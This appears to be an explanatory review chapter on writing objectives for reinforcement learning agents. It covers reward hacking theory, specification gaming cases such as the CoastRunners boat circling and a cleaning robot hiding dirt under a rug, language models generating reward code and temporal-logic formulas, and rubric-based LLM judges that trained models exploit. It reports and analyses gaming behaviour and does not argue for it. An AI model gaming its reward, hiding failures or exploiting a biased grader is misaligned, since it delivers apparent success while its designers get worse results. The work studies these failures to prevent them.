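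The games help explain the mistakes in the goal experiment. Many of the games are about a sequence of events, not a final arrangement of objects. For example, after a player bounces a ball off a wall and catches it, nothing in the room shows that the ball touched the wall. People who think of goals as sequences of events will naturally list the intermediate steps, and a notation that covers only the final state will misrepresent what they meant.

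A fairly small vocabulary covers much of what people came up with. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures in the programs, treating "holds a ball" and "holds a block" as the same. The five most common accounted for almost half of all uses. But 63 structures appeared only once, so a compact language with just the popular ones would leave many people unable to express some part of their game.

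The participants described their games in ordinary English, and the researchers translated the descriptions into these programs by hand, which they concede probably lost something. Another 100 people rated the original games and new ones that a computer model had generated, but they judged qualities such as fun and clarity, not whether a program scores a game as its inventor would. Davidson and colleagues also doubt that every goal has an obvious program, and give "I want to do well in school" as an example. The study is therefore good evidence that formal languages can express many everyday goals, but not that people can write their goals in such languages.

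### What "accessible" has been shown to mean

A language can be accessible because people like it, work faster with it, or make fewer mistakes with it. When researchers compared notations directly, those that did better on one of these measures did not consistently do better on the others.

| Comparison | Preferred | Faster | More often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing goals or rewards | goals | goals | rewards at first, about equal in the follow-ups |
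| Reading goals or rewards | goals | no significant difference | about equal |
| Judging safety from text, trees or formulas | text | not reported | no significant difference |

The first two columns are useful because an engineer who finds a notation pleasant is more likely to use it, and one who writes a goal in half the time could spend the time saved on testing it. But neither column is evidence that accessible objectives are more faithful to what their authors want.

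Error rates from different experiments can't show whether logic is safer than rewards. In these experiments, 28% of researchers' LTL formulas were wrong and 53% of experts' rewards failed. But the formulas were short translations of a given sentence, while the rewards had to produce the right behaviour in twelve layouts. A fair test would have the same people write both a formula and a reward for the same task, then check the behaviour that each one makes optimal, including on maps the writers had not seen.

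## How a simplified objective comes to be gamed

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon off the route where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time, just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

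The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it reflected the aim of finishing. That assumption is reasonable for human players, who head for the finish anyway and pass the targets on the way. But a reward based on the score left out whether the boat finished, how long it took and where it placed in the race.

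It also omitted any rule that a target counts only once. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the course takes 100 steps and has 20 targets worth 1 point each, and that one circuit of the lagoon takes 12 steps and hits three targets. In 96 steps, a circling boat completes eight circuits and scores 24 points, while a boat that hits every target and finishes the course scores 20. If each target counted only once, circling would score only 3 points. Even that rule would not have made the boat finish, because it could collect all 20 targets and stop short of the line.

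Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to badly designed reward shaping. The term fits only loosely, because shaping supplements a reward for the task itself, and by OpenAI's account the game rewarded hitting targets instead of directly rewarding progress.

### When one reward can safely replace another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a replacement is safe. They compare a *proxy reward*, on which the agent trains, with a *true reward*, which ranks policies as the owner would. The two are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in opposite orders:

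$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a policy change that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. This holds in two uninteresting cases: when both rewards rank policies in the same order, which Skalse and colleagues call *equivalent*, and when one reward is *trivial*, meaning that every policy has the same expected return under it.

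A *simplification* lies between these extremes. It may treat unequal policies as equal, but it never reverses a preference or adds one where the true reward has none.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its score is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | A higher proxy score means at least one more mentioned room, and the robot can lose at most one unmentioned room. |
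| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | The attic alone has the higher proxy score (1 against 0), but the bedroom and kitchen together are worth more (2 against 1). |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | Any two rooms are worth more than any one. |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | The attic and bedroom have the higher proxy score (2 against 1), but the kitchen alone is worth more (3 against 2.5). |

Only the proxy in the third row is a simplification. The one in the first row is unhackable, but it ranks the attic above the kitchen, and the owner values them equally.

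An unhackable proxy doesn't guarantee a clean house. The proxy 1, 1, 0 gives no reward for the kitchen, so a robot can get the highest possible score by cleaning the attic and bedroom and leaving the kitchen dirty. The objective is underspecified, and the owner knows only that a higher score never means a worse result.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an author can safely leave out details that together matter less than any single detail mentioned. This is slightly too generous. Suppose the attic is worth 4, the bedroom 5 and the kitchen 2, and the author leaves out the kitchen, as the rule allows. The proxy then ranks the bedroom alone (5) above the attic and kitchen together (4), although their true values are 5 and 6. For this robot, the omitted rooms together must not be worth more than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores.

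### Why chance removes the safe cases

The table assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, even the first row is no longer safe. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another always cleans only the attic. The proxy 1, 1, 0 gives them 0.5 and 1, but their true values are 1.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

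Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies in any environment, any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable. The proof uses *visit counts*, the same discounted frequencies that Abel and colleagues use in their algorithm. For each reward, there is a direction in the space of visit counts along which the return rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

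Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because the policy can still change slightly in every direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result through a more general theorem that also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment.

The opposite holds for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Every true reward then has a proxy that is non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to it. Gradually changing the true reward until the preference between two policies is about to reverse produces such a proxy, under which the two policies have equal value.

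*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the theorem, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The simplest exception is a set of two policies. A reward can only favour one, favour the other or rank them equally, so no proxy of the required kind exists.

A non-trivial simplification is harder to find. Let $d$ be the number of independent ways in which the policies' visit counts differ, and $z$ the number of independent differences that leave the true reward unchanged. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

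$$z \le d - 2$$

For the cleaning robot, $d = 3$ because there are three rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, no two sets of rooms have the same value, so $z = 0$ and a simplification exists. If every room is worth 1, the robot can swap the attic for the bedroom, or the bedroom for the kitchen, without changing the total. Then $z = 2$ and no simplification exists, so an owner who cares equally about all three rooms can't shorten her list without adding or reversing a preference.

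### The price of an unmentioned thing

Specification languages encourage people to write down only what matters to them. The software can't distinguish a fact the author considers unimportant from one she forgot, so it gives both a weight of zero.

Suppose the suitcase robot's owner values a delivery at 10 and an intact lamp at 1, and writes the formula ◇delivered. If every available policy either certainly delivers or certainly doesn't, the formula is safe, because she would give up the lamp for a delivery. But suppose a careful policy delivers 99% of the time and never touches the lamp, while a reckless one always delivers and always breaks it. The careful policy is worth 9.9 + 1 = 10.9 and the reckless one is worth 10, but the formula ranks the reckless one higher. It would do so even if the careful policy delivered 99.99% of the time and the reckless one broke something far more valuable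 than a lamp. Under this formula, any increase in the chance of delivery outweighs any amount of damage the formula doesn't mention.

The result for finite sets doesn't help the designer much, because she has to know what the omitted things are worth to tell whether leaving them out is safe. If she could list all those values, she wouldn't need the simplified objective. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that a reward for one narrow task will always be hackable when it serves as a proxy for everything people value.

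They also concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts every reversal, including those training is very unlikely to reach, and ignores how much true value is at stake. A hackable proxy makes gaming possible, but whether an agent games it depends on what the objective omits and what the agent can find. An omission can lead to gaming when the objective doesn't mention side effects, when it replaces the real aim with a measurable stand-in, or when the software fills in a default.

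### Silence about side effects

An agent has a reason to damage something its objective leaves out if the damage frees up something useful, but not merely because it was left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a set of attributes that a person cares about and that compete for limited resources. They prove that if an agent optimises a proxy that covers only some of these attributes, and the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

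Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of these four attributes. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows how such a system changes from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can go below zero.

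| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so a designer who checks early will conclude that the proxy works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the eventual loss of true value has no limit if the attributes the proxy omits can fall far enough and if each further gain in any attribute adds less value or takes more resources.

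Holding the unmentioned attributes constant removes the problem in their model, because any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. But it would also rule out every improvement from the starting point in the table, where the system already uses all the available attention.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to set social-distancing rules during a simulated epidemic, in a population based on data from Austin, Texas. The proxy covered health and economic costs but omitted political cost. Agents with larger neural networks tightened the rules earlier, while intensive-care use was still low, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions down. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible cause may provoke unrest. Many epidemiologists might call the same policy a success, so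 whether it counts as a failure depends on how heavily the designer weighs political cost.

### A measurable stand-in for the real aim

The boat race is one example of a simplified objective being gamed, and a small experiment shows the same mechanism in a simpler setting. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) placed a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. A simple sensor counted the cells that didn't look dirty. The robot could carry dirt to the bin, one patch at a time, or cover it with a rug, and the sensor reading rose either way.

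Osei first compared two hand-coded policies on 20 layouts, one that always covered dirt and one that always took it to the bin. The covering policy disposed of no dirt and the other disposed of 3.6 patches on average, but their average sensor readings were 24.0 and 23.9, so the readings don't distinguish hiding dirt from removing it.

An agent trained on the sensor then reached a reading of 23 by covering two patches, but delivered no dirt to the bin. Since the reading starts at 20, a third patch must have disappeared some other way, presumably because the robot picked it up and never took it to the bin. Osei's separate tally for this run includes only two patches, which doesn't match the reading. The agent had little reason to learn anything better, because covering dirt takes a single action, whereas actual cleaning requires finding dirt, lifting it, finding the bin and emptying the load.

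### A default that nobody chose

Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for still holding dirt at the end of the 40-step run, and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of cleaning without gaming. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two patches. Osei concludes that the final policy no longer gamed the objective, but the tally for that run includes one penalised event. Because the agent covered nothing, that event must have been a patch it was still holding at the end, which the sensor had counted as clean.

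A constructed case based on these settings shows how a default can produce this behaviour. Suppose an author writes "clean the cells and never finish holding dirt", and the software fills in a penalty of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95, the values that Osei used. Picking up a patch earns 1, so the penalty looks more than large enough. But if the robot picks up the patch at step 10, the penalty arrives 30 steps later, when discounting has reduced it to

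$$2 \times 0.95^{30} \approx 0.43$$

Picking up the patch and holding it is therefore worth 0.57 more than leaving it on the floor. Taking it to the bin would yield more, but a robot that can't reach the bin, or hasn't learned the way, gets the most reward by holding the patch whenever at least 14 steps remain. The author's sentence is correct, so she could reread it without finding the fault. Inkling's hidden scaling and terminal rewards were defaults of the same kind.

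### Whether stronger optimisation makes gaming worse

Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may never find a loophole in the specification. Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this idea. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings (road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents of different strengths on them. They varied the agents' strength mainly by changing the size of the neural network.

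For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these cases the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, for example, the aim was short journeys, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Agents with smaller neural networks learned to merge with little disruption. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

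Training length and fineness of control mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. In most of the settings, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated even where gaming occurred, so a designer who checked the correlation would have been falsely reassured.

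The other four proxies caused no such decline. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded survival with as little shooting as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. (Some agents did exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start.)

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed proxies, so their result of five out of nine does not estimate how often gaming happens. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) covered far more cases in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small environments with random true rewards, blended each reward with a second random one to make proxies of varying quality, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The effect is common but far from universal, at least for random rewards, which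 may not resemble the ones people write.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves the policy through this solid in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face and has to turn. This usually raises the true reward too, but after a turn, the path that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. They also found that the true reward fell less for agents that discount the future heavily.

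Counting the times true reward rises and then falls misses some gaming. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. Osei's first agent is an example of early gaming. Its true reward stayed near zero for all 500 training episodes, so there was no peak to fall from.

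*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the rise and fall also appears in language models, even with methods that have no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes a general explanation, still a hypothesis, that compressing many features into one score gives good and bad behaviours the same score, and that stronger training then pushes the agent towards whichever of them is easiest to produce.

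### The case for short, high-level goals

Designers can cause gaming by what they add to an objective as well as by what they omit, so a longer objective is not necessarily safer. A short goal leaves less room for harmful additions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how little it takes to cause gaming this way, using a three-state example that fits a version of the suitcase robot.

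The robot waits for a suitcase, which takes 100 steps on average. It then has the suitcase for at least one step and receives a reward of -1 for each step it has it. It can either keep holding the suitcase or deliver it for a reward of 100. After a delivery it waits again. If it always delivers at once, a cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 99, which is 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the robot to hold suitcases and changes the penalty of 1 into a reward of 1, a hundredth of the reward for delivery. Delivering at once earns 101 per cycle, or 0.99 per step. Holding the same suitcase forever earns 1 per step, so the robot learns to do that. Under the original reward, this policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

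Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment prone to this kind of gaming. The agent can't often return to the states with high reward, and it can often visit states that lead towards them but have well below average reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, though they interpret the boat race and the circling bicycle in the same way. They also describe an agent that learned to play the game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward inferred from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder and get a key to complete the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it received inferred reward for being there.

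Some evidence from robots also favours plain goals. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two kinds of reward for a robot arm, one that guides it towards its target and one that gives a constant −1 per step until it arrives. Agents trained with the constant penalty did better on reaching tasks with simulated and industrial arms, even when judged by the guiding reward. Training with the constant penalty depends on the agent reaching the goal often enough to learn from it. Where it can't, Sowerby's results suggest a compromise in which intermediate rewards rise towards the goal but stay negative, so that no stage on the way is more attractive than arriving.

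Under a constant penalty, a robot gains nothing by circling, but the original suitcase robot takes the wrong route. Its total penalty is 7 on the wet route and 9 on the dry one, so it drives through the water. This happens because the objective leaves out the wet floor, not because anyone added a faulty shaping term.

Whether shortening an objective helps therefore depends on what the author removes. She can ask whether she would still want something if the robot could reach the goal without it. She wouldn't care whether the robot held the suitcase if the suitcase could reach the desk some other way, so holding it is only a means, and removing the reward for it reduces the scope for gaming. She would still want a dry floor, which is an end in itself, so removing that creates scope for gaming. In the boat race, hitting the targets was a means to finishing, at least for the researchers. Rewarding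 a quick finish instead would have stopped the circling, but the boat could still have rammed its rivals whenever that saved time.

Short goals also don't help when the measurement is flawed. Osei used only potential-based shaping, and the agent still hid the dirt. A goal of only "every cell reads clean" would have the same problem, because hiding dirt under the rug satisfies it too.

A short specification can still produce a shaped reward. SPECTRL adds partial credit for each stage of a task, and Inkling scored the distance to a target at every step. A compiler may therefore reward intermediate steps that the specification omits, and whether an agent can exploit those rewards depends on how the compiler calculates them.

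## Plain-language instructions turned into rewards by language models

The easiest specification language to write is English. An owner who has never heard of temporal logic can say "Take the suitcase to the desk and stay off the wet floor." Researchers now use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text and code, to turn such sentences into rewards. The model can write a reward function as code, translate the sentence into a formula that an ordinary compiler turns into a reward, or score what the agent did directly.

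The owner's sentence leaves open whether the robot may cross the wet floor once it has delivered the suitcase, whether one wheel on the edge of the puddle counts, and how long a detour is acceptable. Another person would guess the answers or ask. Software has to settle these questions too, and the method determines how much the owner can see of how they were settled.

### Writing the reward as code

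*Eureka* (2023) set the pattern for reward code. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. The user supplies a description of the task, the environment's source code and a *fitness function*, which scores a trained agent.
2. The language model writes several candidate reward functions.
3. The software trains an agent on each candidate and scores it with the fitness function.
4. The best candidate and its results go back into the prompt, and the model writes a new batch.
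5. After a set number of rounds, the software returns the reward function with the highest score.

For the suitcase, one candidate might be:

```
def reward(state):
    r = 0.0
    if state.on_wet_tile:
        r -= 0.1
    if state.delivered:
        r += 1.0
    return r
```

The penalty of 0.1 is, as before, too small to keep the robot dry, even though this seems to match the owner's sentence. The sentence contains no numbers, so the language model had to supply one. The model also settled what happens after delivery, when the penalty still applies unless the episode ends. An owner who can program will find both decisions in the code, but she can't tell from the code alone that the penalty is too small, because that depends on the map.

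The fitness function causes a different problem, because Eureka uses it, rather than the English sentence, to choose between candidate rewards. Suppose it counts deliveries in 63 steps, with the robot back at the start after each one. An agent whose reward ignores the water makes nine deliveries and one that stays dry makes seven, so Eureka keeps the reward that leaves out half of the instruction. To prevent this, somebody has to write a fitness function that covers the wet floor, which is much the same work that the English sentence was supposed to save.

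Text2Reward, another early system, relied more on people. According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), it generated reward code from a description of the environment and refined it with human feedback. Later systems mostly improved the search for reward functions. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidates as a tree and has the language model write a new summary of each finished reward function, because the code may no longer match the original idea. This keeps the description consistent with the code, but it doesn't check whether either matches what the user meant.

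In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025), the language model also writes conditions for success and failure, to make the English task description less ambiguous. These conditions are easier to check than a long reward function. But if the model overlooks the wet floor, it may well leave it out of both the reward and the conditions.

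*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier systems for treating a task as a whole, which tends to produce complicated rewards that need human feedback or a long search. Its method splits the task into short subtasks and rewards progress on each. This should make learning easier, but it also brings back intermediate rewards that the user never asked for. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee covers these rewards only if the code happens to define them as a potential difference.

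Reward code written by language models can beat handwritten rewards on a benchmark. In *Text2Touch* (2025), robot hands learned to rotate objects, and the generated rewards consistently outperformed a human-designed one. They also used about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines of code, which makes them easier to inspect. The result provides little evidence about unclear requests, because the number of rotations was already a good measure of what the designers wanted.

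*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three requirements for generated reward code: it must compile, run, and accurately reflect the original intent. A computer can check the first two, but researchers have to ask people about the third.

### Success on the wrong task

In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues asked each participant to watch a video of a simulated robot arm and write, in any words, what it should do differently. The system generated new rewards in a single round and trained new policies on them, and the participant chose among videos of the results. The researchers collected 116 requests in 35 sequences of two to four.

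One participant wrote "no, get it to the center". ROSETTA handled the request in four steps:

1. *Grounding.* A language model received images and data from the last run, along with the earlier requests. It worked out that "it" was the ball and "the center" was the middle of the target. It took "no" as a complaint about the performance, since the goal had not changed, and kept an earlier request for the robot to start further back. Then it wrote all of this out as a clear instruction.
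2. *Staging.* The model planned the task in stages and described in words what to reward in each.
3. *Coding.* A second language model turned the plan into several versions of the reward function, using a checklist of advice on reward design.
4. *Training and choice.* The software trained policies on up to three versions, and the participant picked a favourite from the videos.

The first step removes most of the ambiguity and produces a plain English sentence that any user could check. In the experiment, however, participants judged the videos.

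| Measure | Who or what decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participant more satisfied than before | the participant | 86% of requests |
| Success rate of the trained policies | a test in the generated code | 87% |
| Match between the request and the code | robotics experts | 78% |

Srivastava and colleagues calculated the 78% by multiplying the experts' separate ratings for grounding, staging and coding, so it is not the share of rewards that matched. If the three ratings were equal, each would be about 92%.

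The success rate is the least informative of these numbers because ROSETTA wrote its own test for success. When a request was phrased unusually, ROSETTA sometimes ignored most of it and returned the old reward almost unchanged, and the robot then succeeded at a task the participant no longer wanted. Removing the grounding step made this more common, so success rates looked good while satisfaction fell.

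The test could also be too strict. One participant asked the robot to push a ball onto the table next to a bin. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it there, but the participant preferred a video of a feeble push from a policy with a success rate of zero. This participant cared more about how the robot moved the ball than where it ended up, and the request didn't make that clear. Across all requests, only 66% of the policies that people chose had the highest success rate available.

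The satisfaction figure is closer to what matters, but it also makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because participants compared the new video with one they had just asked to change and could choose the best of several. A short video also can't show what the robot would do on a different map. ROSETTA's language models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, are now old. Newer ones would probably ground requests better, but they would still need a test of success that they had not written themselves.

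### From an English sentence to a formula

If a language model translates the suitcase sentence into temporal logic, it first picks the labels *wet* and *delivered*. Then it has to choose between a permanent ban on getting wet (□¬wet ∧ ◇delivered) and a ban that ends with delivery (¬wet U delivered), both of which are reasonable readings. An ordinary compiler then builds the automaton and the reward from the chosen formula, which involves no guessing.

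A temporal logic formula shows exactly how the language model interpreted the instruction, and it means the same thing on every map. That makes it a much better record of the decision than a penalty of 0.1 in code. But the owner has to understand the formula, and even trained people often misread temporal logic.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, therefore translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. For the suitcase, the user would see something like "always not wet holds, and eventually delivered holds" or "not wet holds until delivered holds". The wording is clumsy because fixed rules produce it, but for the same reason it can't gloss over a mistake as a friendly summary by a language model might. Bayat and colleagues have not yet tested how often users catch errors this way.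 (Their software computes a controller directly from the formula and uses no reward, but the translation step is the same.)

To measure accuracy, they generated 1,475 formulas, most of them at random, and used rules to turn them into English. Three language models then paraphrased the sentences, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, instead took 15 requirements from real software documents, had six models translate each one five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand.

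| Material | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements from software documents | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Descriptions of generated formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% |
| Similar formulas, phrased as instructions to a robot among coloured regions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

The first two rows give the best model in each test. Only slightly older systems scored much lower, but the tests differ too much to read these numbers as a trend. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o got 8% right without examples, and a specially built translator got 28%. Yet 94% of the translator's formulas were well formed, so a formula that the software accepts can easily have the wrong meaning.

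The 68% figure probably understates how well current models handle everyday requests, because some of the generated formulas nest temporal operators nine levels deep, which is more than an everyday request would need. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the English sentence made little difference.

The drop to 48% is more worrying for robots. These instructions named regions on a map, so the model had to match the words to the robot's labels as well as get the logic right. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) also found a severe decline when translators had to match words to labels. Li and colleagues compare an agent that can't make such connections to an employee whose boss says to "get the *dax*".

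Bayat and colleagues' software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements it could handle, and each controller satisfied its formula. In such a system, nearly all the risk comes from translating English into logic.

Short sentences can be hard to translate. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the attempts at it were right. The models tended to write that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted, which leaves open what happens when one of them does hold. An owner might similarly say "You may cross the wet floor, except at night". The same mistake would give the first of these formulas instead of the second:

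$$\Box(\neg night \to allowed) \qquad\qquad \Box(night \to \neg wet)$$

The first formula is true of a robot that drives through the water every night, so a correctly compiled reward would give that robot the highest score. Another requirement let only the person who started a call talk, while others could listen. The models often covered the speaker and left out the listeners, or the reverse. 27% of the attempts succeeded.

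Omissions of this kind were the most common fault, accounting for 32 of roughly 115 wrong formulas, while 23 could be true when the requirement was violated. Repeated attempts help, since most models produced at least one correct formula in five attempts for 93% of the requirements. But Newcomb and Ochoa point out that picking the correct one takes some knowledge of temporal logic, which the user was trying to avoid needing.

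Sometimes the English is at fault. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that a requirement in a standard test set contains the words "but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", and that its meaning was unclear even with the official answer. A person given that instruction would ask for a clearer one, but a model being tested on translation accuracy has to produce a formula.

Language models also distort meaning when they only rephrase English. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about nine percentage points. A user who confirms a fluent paraphrase may therefore be approving something that differs from the formula, which is a good reason to show the clumsy version.

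### A language model as the judge

In the third method, a language model reads an instruction and a record of what the agent did, and returns a score that serves as the reward, so no code or formula is needed to specify the objective. Developers mainly use this method to train other language models, whose behaviour is the answers they write. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that for open-ended questions, researchers have turned to *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one.

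Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and to 0 otherwise, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

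Suppose a patient asks why her blood count has fallen during pregnancy, and the model is told to give a good medical answer. A rubric author turns "good" into three weighted criteria: the answer explains that plasma increases more than red blood cells (weight 5), advises her to see a doctor (3), and mentions iron deficiency (2). A short, accurate answer that omits only the advice to see a doctor earns 0.7, while a rambling answer that meets all three criteria but also recommends a dangerous dose of iron earns 1.0.

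The author can fix this by adding "makes a false or dangerous claim" with a weight of −5. The short answer then scores 12/15 = 0.8 and the rambling one 10/15 = 0.67. This works only if she thinks to add the criterion and the judge classifies the claim as dangerous.

The author and the judge therefore both resolve ambiguity. The author decides what counts as good, in English that anyone can read, and the judge then decides whether each answer meets each criterion. If the suitcase robot's owner wrote "stays off the wet floor", the judge would decide whether one wheel on the edge breaks this rule, and might decide differently on the next run. A judge can explain its verdicts, but nobody reads thousands of them during training.

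### Training against written criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues tested both decisions. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and used a panel of three more capable models to check the results. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

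| Questions | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Scientific | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was undeserved. On a separate medical test, that model's score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted things the answer only implied, or accepted an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required claim.

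The second problem lay in the criteria, and a better judge did not solve it. After the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared answers from the trained model and the original model. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

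The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. The formula allows negative weights, but none of the criteria in these data had one. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes, for example, that a model can satisfy a criterion about medical advice by adding a standard disclaimer, without real thought about safety.

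Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and call their evidence about the criteria correlational. Their final judges were also language models, not doctors or patients. But a quirk of the judges is unlikely to explain the result, because the same panel reversed its preference when the rubric was removed.

Written criteria don't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on expert-written criteria for following instructions gave answers a third shorter, and the number that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. When a different judge graded new answers, the improvement remained but was not statistically significant.

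Two methods offer partial remedies, though neither can supply a criterion missing from the rubric. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained its judge to agree with human experts on each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes the rubric harder to exploit. Hiding 30–50% of the criteria worked best.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* takes a more relaxed view, arguing that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Much depends on the kind of error. If a judge reverses its yes-or-no verdict at random with probability $q$, an answer that deserves a reward of $r$ receives on average

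$$q + (1-2q)\,r$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, better answers still earn more. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates random errors from those that follow a pattern by modelling a judge's score as the true quality plus a bias plus random noise. A model in training can't learn to produce favourable noise, but it can learn to write the long or confident answers that a biased judge overrates. The rising shares in the weak judge's runs seem to come from this kind of bias.

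### When training teaches a model to serve its grader

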